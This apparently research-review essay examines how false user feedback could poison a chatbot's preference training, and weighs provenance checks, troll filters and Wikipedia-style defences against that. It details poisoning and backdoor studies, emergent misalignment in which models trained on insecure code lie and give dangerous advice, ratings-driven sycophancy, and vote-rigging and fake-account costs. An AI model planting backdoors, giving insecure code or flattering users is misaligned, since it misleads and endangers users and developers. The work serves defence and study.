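| Insecure code | KTO | 53% after | 60% after |
| An invented animal exists | DPO | 11% after | 5% after |

The 65% came from requests that also contained the question later used as the target. Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer checking for broad damage would have seen nothing wrong.

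The multiple-choice figures are less alarming than they look, because a model picking at random between two options would choose the false one half the time. A 51% rate therefore suggests that the model had become unsure whether the animal exists, and 65% suggests a modest lean towards believing it. The fake news result is stronger, because the model began well below chance and ended well above it.

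The attack mostly failed on open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. Hillel and colleagues found that with training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to what it had learned in pretraining. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, 5,000 of them poisoned with false votes, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

Insecure code was the exception. After only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's solutions disabled the check that a program is connected to the genuine server. Hillel and colleagues suggest that new behaviour built on existing knowledge is easier to teach than a new fact that contradicts it. The model could already write the code both ways, so the votes only had to make the insecure way more likely. If that is right, voting is a poor way to teach a model new facts, though it is fairly effective at bringing out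 bad behaviour the model is already capable of.

The choice of objective also made a large difference. The 11% with DPO, measured relative to the untrained model, is far below the 51% with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues describe the results as comparable. They tested DPO in only one configuration, so it is hard to say how much protection it offers.

For comparison, Hillel and colleagues also wrote the false answers into the training data themselves. With the same number of poisoned examples, the model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference tuning can evidently teach a model a false fact very well, and the attacker's difficulty is getting that fact into the training data through votes. A user who corrects an answer by editing it writes the replacement text, so if the pipeline trains directly on that text, the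 user has much of the control that the voting attacker lacked. The researchers didn't test edits, but their results suggest that a false edit could do far more harm than a false thumbs-up.

### Whether the number or the share matters

More honest feedback makes an attack harder if the attack needs a fixed share of the feedback to be false, but not if it needs a fixed number of false votes. Suppose a product collects a million pieces of feedback for each round of training. If an attack only works when 1% of the feedback is false, it takes 10,000 false votes. If 100 false votes are enough regardless of the amount of honest feedback, one person could cast them in a few evenings.

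Hillel and colleagues found evidence that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the fake financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poisoned examples.

A much larger pretraining experiment led to the same conclusion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Here, a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents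 made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Souly and colleagues repeated the test in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned between 0.01% and 5% of a preference dataset so that a trigger made models mention a chosen company or politician. In the formulas they fitted for three models, each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency of the mentions by between 1.8 and 6.2, though this can't continue for long, since a frequency can't exceed 100%. These results are reported by share, but they don't contradict the other two experiments. The dataset stayed the same size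 throughout, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The finding that only the number of poisoned examples matters has an important limit. In the fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a clean one in which the model refused a harmful request. They increased only the harmless data on other subjects, by a hundredfold. Hillel and colleagues also diluted their poison with general feedback. They suggest this didn't help because the general feedback pushed the model in unrelated directions, while the false votes all pushed it the same way.

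Honest feedback on the same question should cancel false feedback much better than honest feedback on other subjects does, though none of the three studies tested this. If so, a few hundred votes on a rare disease might protect a claim about it, while a million votes on recipes and emails would not. False corrections would then be most dangerous on obscure subjects, where few other users will object. Developers also have the most to learn from expert users on those subjects.

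Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that in small models, poisoned examples that had little effect alone could create a backdoor once the researchers added similar clean examples without the trigger. The models probably learned from the contrast which feature to link the behaviour to.

Giving corrections extra weight in training reduces the number of false ones an attacker needs. If corrections carry triple weight, 100 false ones should have the same effect as 300 at normal weight. In practice the effect may be somewhat smaller. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples had less effect when many of them shared a batch, the group of examples used for a single update. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Extra weight makes each update larger but doesn't increase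 the number of updates.

What a model learns from false feedback also has to survive later training. Souly and colleagues saw one backdoor fade slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text, but they didn't test whether backdoors survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this in models of up to 4 billion parameters. With one type of poison, the largest model's backdoor worked 1.1% of the time after pretraining, 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 12.5% after reinforcement learning. These estimates have wide uncertainty, and in the smallest model the rate never rose much above 3%. Still, post-training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, and it sometimes makes a nearly inactive one work more often.

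### How a narrow lesson spreads

A model's values are the ways it tends to judge and act across many unrelated situations. An attacker could try to change one directly. In another part of their study, Fu and colleagues took pairs of answers, swapped which one was marked as preferred on a chosen quality, and added a trigger to the prompt. A user who chooses between two answers could do much the same. With 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points across 22 models, as scored by a reward model. Truthfulness fell by 2 to 20 points and honesty by at most 12. Honesty may have fallen less because models learn it more firmly, or because the paired answers differed less in honesty, so swapping them taught the models less.

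A less direct method has worked better. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. This is called emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behavior that conflicts with what the model's developers and users intend. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Training on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, at least in the original tests. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would give a user insecure code without warning.

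Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and every set of wrong advice made it broadly misaligned. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and they are also the errors that someone reviewing corrections is most likely to miss.

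They got a similar result when they used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This is closer to user feedback, because the model received only a score and never saw a bad answer written by someone else. But the grader rewarded wrong answers consistently, which real users would rarely do across a whole subject.

Wang and colleagues explain the spread in terms of characters. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate the many kinds of people who wrote or appear in its training text. Training it to give bad advice can strengthen its imitation of the sort of character who would do that, including the character's other habits. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better,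 which is good evidence that the pattern helps to cause the misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject and stay the same otherwise. But a general solution, in which the model behaves badly on other subjects too, fits the training data better and is more robust to perturbation. Adding a KL penalty made the narrow solution learnable. RLHF uses the same kind of penalty, which might limit how far the effects of false corrections spread, though none of these studies tested this on user feedback.

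### How much bad data it takes, and how easily it wears off

Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong (1,500 examples) or 75% of the code was insecure (4,500 examples).

Far fewer bad examples are enough if no good advice is mixed in with them. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 300, had slightly more effect than training on all of them, while training on 1% had little effect. Some examples also had more effect than others, so the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% the researchers chose.

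The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and graders, but it suggests that good advice counteracts bad advice on the same subject. This fits the idea that dilution works when the clean data covers the same question. A few hundred false corrections could matter a great deal in a small, separate training run, such as one for a company's specialised assistant, but much less in a large run with plenty of sound advice on the same topics.

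The effect is also easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, and 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training for the same number of steps on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced it to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that just 40 good examples sharply reduced misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model, and suggests that the whole phenomenon may be brittle and superficial. A product that keeps training on mostly sound feedback would be doing this kind of retraining all the time.

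Some of the lower misalignment rates may not be caused by bad data. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, reports rates of 4.5% and 5.9% after fine-tuning on data that wasn't malicious, including a set of preferences for toilet humour. Those rates are about the same as the 4.0% reported elsewhere for insecure code. Almost any fine-tuning might disturb a model's safety training enough to produce a few bad answers in a hundred. That could explain rates of this size, but it can't explain 45%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment is uneven across test questions, so an average rate hides large differences between them.

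A bigger problem with the reassuring results is that standard questions can miss the misalignment that remains. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt also told it to format its answer like code. The helpful conversations had taught the model to behave well in conversations that resembled them.

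They also trained models on recipes, including some for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Similarly, a campaign of false corrections about one subject might damage a model's behavior only when that subject comes up, so a developer's general tests wouldn't detect the damage.

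Training on clean data afterward worked better than mixing it in. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, even with the code formatting. That is about ten times the rate without the formatting, but still low after a deliberate attempt to corrupt the model.

### When a false fact affects conduct

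False factual corrections can affect a model's values, even when the error is harmless in itself, like a wrong date or capital city. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to nonsensical. None of the answers had harmful content. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and over 60% of the time after training on the most wrong mathematics.

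In all four subjects, the more strongly the model disbelieved the false answers before training, the worse it behaved afterwards. Belief here is measured, for example, by how much probability the model gives to the true answer when shown both the true and the false one. After training, the models wrote wrong answers to open questions but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice tests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment, because the model learns to say things it represents as false and this tendency generalises.

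Hillel and colleagues saw the reverse, with false votes changing the model's multiple-choice answers but mostly not its open-ended ones. The training methods and models were different, but the contrast shows that a single type of question isn't enough to tell whether a model has adopted a false claim.

Nonsensical answers are unlikely to survive a developer's filters, so a second experiment was more realistic. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues picked 12 recent events on which the model strongly favoured the true outcome, and trained separate copies to give a false one. They generated the false data either by instructing a model to assert the false outcome or by giving a model a coherent account of a world in which that outcome was true. Data from the instructed model led to more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Across events, copies that still represented the truth more strongly after training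 behaved worse.

A terse false correction probably resembles the first version more than the second, since it tells the model what to say without giving a reason to believe it. The same might apply to a true correction about a recent event that the model has good reason to think didn't happen, because the training example would look false to the model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues make this point about knowledge updates in general, but they didn't test events from after the model's training data ended. They also used only supervised fine-tuning on answers, so the effect of preference methods such as DPO is unknown. Still, their work suggests that a correction with an explanation or a source may be safer to train on than a bare instruction.

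### Why screening misses it

Developers can screen data before training on it, but common screens look for harmful content, which false facts usually don't contain. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran their false-fact datasets through a safety classifier, which flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset. A language model judging harmfulness flagged at most 1.2%. Both screens caught between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

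People have trouble predicting what a dataset will do. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), participants correctly identified a dataset's side effect 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A language model acting as auditor was right 57% of the time.

Measuring the model's internal activity did detect the false facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found stronger signs of dishonesty and hallucination when the model processed false datasets than when it processed matching true ones, though the measurements didn't predict which dataset would cause more misalignment.

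A developer might use such a signal to flag suspicious corrections. But it measures disagreement with what the model already believes, and good factual corrections disagree with those beliefs too. The most useful corrections are those where the user is right and the model is confidently wrong, and the signal can't distinguish these from lies. It could show which corrections need checking, but someone would still have to check them against outside evidence.

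### From experiments to live products

None of these researchers tried to shift a production model's values through its feedback buttons. Some changed commercial models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning them on examples they chose themselves, but users of the public chatbot can't choose its training examples.

Hillel and colleagues came closest to testing the voting attack on a commercial model. They got GPT-5 to produce the chosen falsehood in 43% of attempts. For the attack to succeed, the votes would still have to enter the training data, get past whatever filters the company uses, and outweigh any honest feedback on the same question. The researchers could not evaluate companies' safeguards, and they contacted the major providers about the weakness.

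The closest thing to a real case was an accident. In OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped make the model sycophantic. Sycophancy shows up across many unrelated conversations, so it counts as a change in values. The ratings came from a very large number of people who mostly liked being agreed with. The case therefore shows that feedback buttons can change a production model's behavior when many users lean the same way, but it isn't evidence of what a few hundred hostile accounts could do.

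A developer could settle how much false feedback it takes to change a model's beliefs and values by running an experiment. It would add a known number of false corrections to a copy of its real feedback, run the full training pipeline with its usual filters and weights, and test the resulting model with open-ended questions on the subject of the false corrections and on unrelated subjects. It would repeat the run with different amounts of honest feedback on the same subject. Only a company with a live product has the data to do this.

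## Provenance: what the record of a correction can establish

In several experiments, a few hundred pieces of false feedback changed the models, and common safety screens rarely flag a false fact. A developer can also examine a correction's provenance, the record of who gave it, in what context, and what happened to it afterwards.

Suppose a coding assistant correctly uses %m for the month in Python's date-formatting code, and a user objects that it should be %M, which actually gives the minutes. A good record would help the developer answer four separate questions:

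| Question | What the record might contain | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Which account sent the correction? | The account is a week old and has sent 40 corrections | Identity |
| Does a distinct person stand behind the account? | Fifty other accounts share its payment card | Identity |
| In what context did the output arise? | The user had told the assistant to write %m, then objected to it | Honesty and relevance |
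| What happened next? | The user's version printed the minutes, and the user changed it back | Honesty and accuracy |

Knowing which account or person sent a correction doesn't establish that it is true, since even a verified customer can lie. Identity helps indirectly by letting a developer compare the correction with the same user's other feedback and count fifty accounts with one owner as one opinion. An anonymous correction can still be right, and its context and what happened afterward can be evidence that it was honest.

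### Votes on words the user dictated

The voting attack that Hillel and colleagues tested depended on prompts that would look odd to anyone who read them. One told the model to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the model should reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle that likes eating apples, and if tails, that a wag isn't a recognised species. The attacker then approved the false sentence whenever it appeared. Qwen 2.5-7B produced it 47% of the time, and Zephyr-7B-beta included it in 68% of its replies.

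A developer who stored only the answer and the thumbs-up would take the vote as support for the claim that wags exist. With the prompt as well, the developer would see only that a user approved of a sentence the user had written. That approval is weak evidence about how the model answers when someone simply asks what a wag is, and it would be weak even if the user were honest and playing a game.

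A developer could check for this by asking the model the question several times without the user's instructions. If the approved answer never appears, the vote reflects the instructions more than the model's normal behaviour. Another check, which takes less compute, is to measure how much of the answer's wording was already in the prompt. Both checks would also flag innocent requests, such as pasting in a paragraph and asking for it back with the spelling fixed. An attacker could get around the second check by hinting at the falsehood instead of stating it.

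A user's settings can affect what a correction means. When a user clicks a thumbs button, Anthropic stores any custom style or conversation preferences along with the conversation. A complaint that an answer was too short means something different if the user had chosen a terse style.

### What happened after the correction

What happens after a correction is most useful for checking factual corrections that a computer can test. A developer can run the code with %M and with %m and see which one prints the month, without knowing anything about the user. For an intent correction, the better sign is whether the user kept the edit. Someone who changes the date format and keeps it for a month probably meant it. Norm corrections have no such test, because nothing that happens later will settle whether an assistant ought to ask before it rewrites a file.

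Later behaviour is also harder to fake than a click, because someone would have to keep a false edit in a working project for, say, a month. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts several user behaviours at several points in time, instead of one positive reaction. The separate predictions make reward hacking easier to diagnose, because a developer can see which behaviour the model being trained is exploiting and penalise it.

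A correction that works in use can still be wrong. The insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment runs at least as reliably as the secure version, because it doesn't stop when it can't confirm that it has reached the genuine server. A developer who trusted corrections because the corrected code ran would have accepted the insecure version.

### Judging a correction by its author's other feedback

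When the context and aftermath don't show whether a correction is right, a developer can look at how accurate the same user's other feedback has been. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this idea at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, measures how well a small classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when some of the labellers are trolls.

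The messages came from an existing collection of 30,000, of which 10% were unsafe. Paid workers had written half of them to be hard to classify, for example by being offensive without using rude words. Each experiment used only 200 training messages, about ten per simulated user. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls of one type. The table gives the error rate on a clean test set, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally.

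| Trolls in the mix | What they did | No filter | Message filter | User and message filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All users were helpers | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary | Flipped 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Did the same with hard messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe | Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
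| Lazy | Often labelled at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight | Sent only hard unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

To cross-check users' labels, Ju and colleagues split the training data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and had it predict the labels in the remaining part. The message filter drops each message whose label disagrees with the prediction. The combined filter first drops everything from users who disagree with the predictions too often, then drops individual messages from the rest. Removing whole users without the second step worked less well, with a 23% error rate for ordinary trolls, because it also threw away the labels that trolls got right.

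Another method gives each message a score that mixes its own trustworthiness with its author's:

$$s(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the cross-checking classifier gives to the label the user chose, and $g(x)$ is the average of $f$ over that user's other messages. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each gets, and the method removes messages that score below a threshold. Suppose a user marks a borderline message as safe, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.55. With $\alpha=0.5$, the message scores 0.725 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.375 if they average 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would keep the message in the first case and remove it in the second.

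This softer method had a 15% error rate with ordinary trolls, slightly worse than the combined filter, but it did no harm when everyone was a helper. With ordinary trolls, the combined filter caught 83% of the bad examples and the softer method caught 95%, but 46% and 48% of what they removed was good.

This can work even when half the users are trolls and the classifier learns from their labels too, because ordinary trolls flipped only 80% of their labels, so 60% of all the labels were still right. When Ju and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels to half, the error rate without a filter rose to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

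Gaslight trolls defeated every filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the same kind of message, so nothing contradicted the trolls' labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because the combined filter removed 63% of the gaslighters' examples and the error rate still rose. A campaign of false corrections about an obscure drug or a small company would look much the same, with many false reports and no honest ones. The method could also reject accurate corrections, because a specialist who corrects a common misconception disagrees with a classifier trained on everyone else's labels and so looks like a troll.

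Ju and colleagues then turned to real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Paid workers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three workers labelled each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. Scoring a message together with its author's other messages identified the bad ones better than scoring it alone. This supports the general idea, but the task was to spot bad messages, many of them openly rude, whereas someone planting a false correction has every reason to be polite.

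A newer method, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), can also use comparisons from people who are reliably wrong. It learns a trust value for each person, which is positive for those who agree with the reward the model has learned so far, near zero for those whose answers look random, and negative for those who consistently say the opposite. It then reverses the labels from people with negative trust. The method needs a reliable majority, because if the model initially learned from false labels, it would reverse the accurate ones.

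### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

All these methods depend on each person's feedback staying under one account. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many accounts to look like many people. If each account sends only one message, Ju and colleagues' formula has no other messages from that user to average, and the method can only evaluate the message by itself.

Researchers have studied this kind of manipulation most closely on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes, using the formula on which reward models are usually based. The votes affect a model's rank rather than its training, but the problem of trusting anonymous judgements is similar.

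*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker first has to work out which model wrote each answer. A simple classifier based on the words in an answer could do this with over 95% accuracy on well-chosen prompts. The attacker then votes for the target model whenever it appears and otherwise does nothing.

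Moving a model up or down by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127, and lifting the lowest-ranked one four places took 381. The attacker would need far more prompts than votes, because the site picks the models at random. The 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts, and a site could notice that much activity.

An attacker can avoid most of that waste because a model's rank also depends on how its rivals do against each other. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who votes on every pair, including pairs without the target model. A few hundred votes can be enough to raise the target's rank. With 20,000 votes, target models rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target.

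Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that manipulating under 2% of about 100,000 votes could move many models up two or three places. The number of votes an attacker needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of honest votes. In the poisoning experiments, by contrast, extra honest data on other subjects gave little protection. Every honest vote on a leaderboard affects the same ranking, so this fits the idea that honest feedback protects best when it concerns the same question as the false feedback.

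Fleisig and colleagues also found that an attacker can move the ranking with honest votes by choosing prompts that suit the target model. Adding battles in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th, and as few as 500 well-chosen prompts affected some models. Checking who cast these votes, or whether they meant them, would reveal nothing wrong. The manipulation shows only as a cluster of similar prompts. Users' corrections could distort training in the same way if one group corrected the model only on subjects where it wanted the model to change.

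The attacks in all three studies were simulations. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no actual attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

### Catching a rigged account

The simulations also tested defences based on each user's record. One compares a user's votes with how visitors normally vote and flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users look as unusual. This catches an attacker who votes at random on pairs without the target model, but misses one who votes in those pairs for whichever model is higher in the public ranking. The site could detect such an imitator by publishing slightly wrong scores and checking whose votes copy the errors, but honest readers would then get a less accurate ranking.

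Min and colleagues confirmed that an attacker gives up little by casting some normal votes to avoid detection. When about 20% of their attacker's votes were normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. They then tried a filter that ignores accounts and discards votes that contradict a strong expectation about which model should win. It reduced the attack's gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. A similar filter for corrections would also discard some of the most useful ones.

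A more basic problem is that few ordinary visitors leave enough of a record to judge. The 1.7 million votes came from 477,322 users, or about 3.5 votes each. A developer has to decide how far to trust newcomers. Trusting them fully lets an attacker keep opening new accounts, but distrusting them means ignoring most honest users too. Wikipedia, which also gives established editors more trust than new ones, faces the same choice.

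### What an account costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost of an attack:

$$\text{cost}=\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, $m$ is the number each account can take before the site blocks it, and the brackets mean rounding up. The three prices are for an account, an action and the classifier that identifies the models. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the attack costs about as much as the classifier, at most \$440.

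Login requirements raise the price of an account, and usage limits raise the number of accounts an attacker needs, but accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what vendors charge to get fake accounts through text-message verification. The vendors run farms of thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes sent to them. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of \$0.26 in the United States, \$0.10 in Britain and \$4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

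If Chatbot Arena required a verified phone and allowed 100 prompts per account, the 206,000 prompts needed to lift the fifth-ranked model to first would take 2,060 accounts. At American prices, the accounts would cost about \$540 and the whole attack, including the classifier, about \$980. At Japanese prices, the whole attack would cost about \$10,600. Both totals are small compared with the commercial value of a top ranking.

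Charging for actions looks more promising in the formula. If the site rejected any prompt that someone had used before, the attacker would need to train a new classifier for each prompt, at an estimated \$2.20 each, and the same attack would cost over \$450,000. However, Min and colleagues' classifier could identify models from prompts it hadn't trained on, so an attacker might not have to pay that.

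An attack on a chatbot's training would be cheaper because the attacker already knows which model is answering, so there is no classifier to build, and every prompt can be useful. Hillel and colleagues' experiments used 200 false votes. Casting all 200 from separate accounts would cost about \$52 at the American price, and a limit on each account's influence wouldn't prevent it. Even that figure may be too high, since people generally don't need to verify a phone to use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* But the estimate leaves out the filters the votes would still have to get past.

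Stricter identity checks make accounts more expensive to buy but don't prevent their sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that sells TikTok accounts already verified under China's real-name rules, and another that sells Google advertising accounts with a high trust level for up to €300. The buyer of such an account also gets a stranger's identity or good reputation.

### When a program sends the feedback

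Even an account with one real owner may send corrections that no person wrote, because users now have software agents supervise other agents. If a supervising agent checks an invoice function and writes "wrong date format, it should be year-month-day", its message arrives where the user's own would. An agent that accepts every suggested edit also produces approvals that reflect nobody's judgement.

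An agent's correction may be better than a person's, because the agent can run the code, read the documentation and attach the error message. But the usual argument that users mean their corrections because making one takes effort doesn't apply to agents. Agents built on the same software will also tend to make the same mistakes, so matching corrections from a thousand honest customers might be no more evidence than a single correction.

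Tests that block programs, such as CAPTCHA picture puzzles, would exclude useful agents as well as malicious ones, and attackers can pay a service to solve them. A more useful record would include which program wrote the correction, on whose behalf and on what evidence. Honest agents could easily supply this, but dishonest ones would pose as people, and they are getting better at it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge cite a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

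### What a long record costs in privacy

A developer has to link a person's past feedback together to judge them by it, and some providers promise to remove that link. Anthropic says it removes the user's ID from consumers' feedback and doesn't combine the feedback with their other conversations. If so, it can't average a user's trustworthiness across conversations. Google's privacy notice for its Gemini apps, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allows the company to keep reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

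OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* focuses more on consent and removing personal details. People can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they then click a thumbs button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. The company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but the policy doesn't specify whether feedback stays linked to an account.

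Unlinked feedback is also harder to clean up. If a developer discovers that one seller ran 300 accounts, it can remove their corrections from the next training run only if it still has a record of which corrections came from those accounts.

As a compromise, the company could attach a coarse label, such as "established account, no known abuse", before removing the ID. The label would reveal much less than a full history, though the company would still have to score its users. It would also do little to help detect a group of accounts that had all behaved well until the attack. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review, lists the trade-off between privacy guarantees and model quality as an open problem.

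Asking people to identify themselves can also change the feedback they give. The researchers who simulated the Chatbot Arena attacks warn that visitors may use the site differently once they no longer feel anonymous. People asking a chatbot about their health, their employer or their politics would be the most likely to hold back, so a developer could lose honest corrections on the subjects where they are scarce.

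Collecting evidence about context also reduces users' privacy. The developer needs the conversation to interpret the vote, and removing the account ID doesn't make it anonymous if the user mentioned their name or pasted in their company's code. To see whether someone keeps an edit, the developer has to monitor their project for longer. Testing a factual correction directly is much less intrusive, since a developer can find out what %M prints without knowing who asked.

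## What Wikipedia's defences against vandalism show

Wikipedia has accepted changes from strangers since 2001, so its volunteers have long experience of deciding how far to trust newcomers. An edit resembles a user's correction to a model, because in both cases somebody thinks the existing text is wrong and supplies a replacement. Most edits are honest, but some are vandalism, ranging from insults to carefully written hoaxes. Volunteers usually remove vandalism by reverting the page to an earlier version.

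### Account thresholds and protected pages

Anyone can edit most articles on most Wikipedias, but administrators can protect a page that vandals keep attacking. On English Wikipedia, only accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits can edit a semi-protected page. A stricter level requires 30 days and 500 edits, and only administrators can edit a fully protected page. In 2006, after the comedian Stephen Colbert encouraged his television audience to vandalise the article on elephants, administrators protected many elephant-related articles.

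Protection works well against people acting on impulse, but less well against someone willing to prepare, since ten harmless edits over four days take little effort. It also turns away honest newcomers. Hill and Shaw (2021), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied a related barrier in 136 cases where a wiki suddenly began requiring people to log in. The requirement deterred a large share of low-quality edits, but the vast majority of the edits it deterred were better ones. A barrier can block more good edits than bad ones even if it deters vandals at a higher rate, because good edits are more common. For example, if a wiki gets 900 good edits and 100 bad ones, a barrier that stops 30% of the good edits and 60% of the bad ones blocks 270 good edits and 60 bad ones.

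### ClueBot NG

On English Wikipedia, a program called ClueBot NG checks new edits and reverts likely vandalism, usually within seconds. It scores each edit with a neural network that its developers trained on edits people had labelled as vandalism or constructive. To choose the cut-off score for reverting an edit, the operators first decide what share of constructive edits they are willing to revert by mistake. They then use labelled edits kept out of training to find the cut-off that catches the most vandalism within that limit.

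The limit was 0.25% during the bot's trial, which is discussed in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010). One of the people running it called this "an acceptable price" for eliminating over half of vandalism. According to the bot's documentation, the operators later tightened the limit to 0.1%, and the bot caught about 55% of vandalism under the old limit and 40% under the new one.

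Suppose 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism. If the bot is allowed to revert 0.25% of good edits, it reverts 275 acts of vandalism and about 24 good edits. If the limit is 0.1%, it reverts 200 acts of vandalism and about 10 good edits. The looser limit therefore catches 75 more acts of vandalism but wrongly reverts 14 more good edits. Under that limit, about 8% of the bot's reverts are mistaken, although it reverts only 0.25% of good edits. People call both percentages the "false-positive rate", so published figures are easy to misread.

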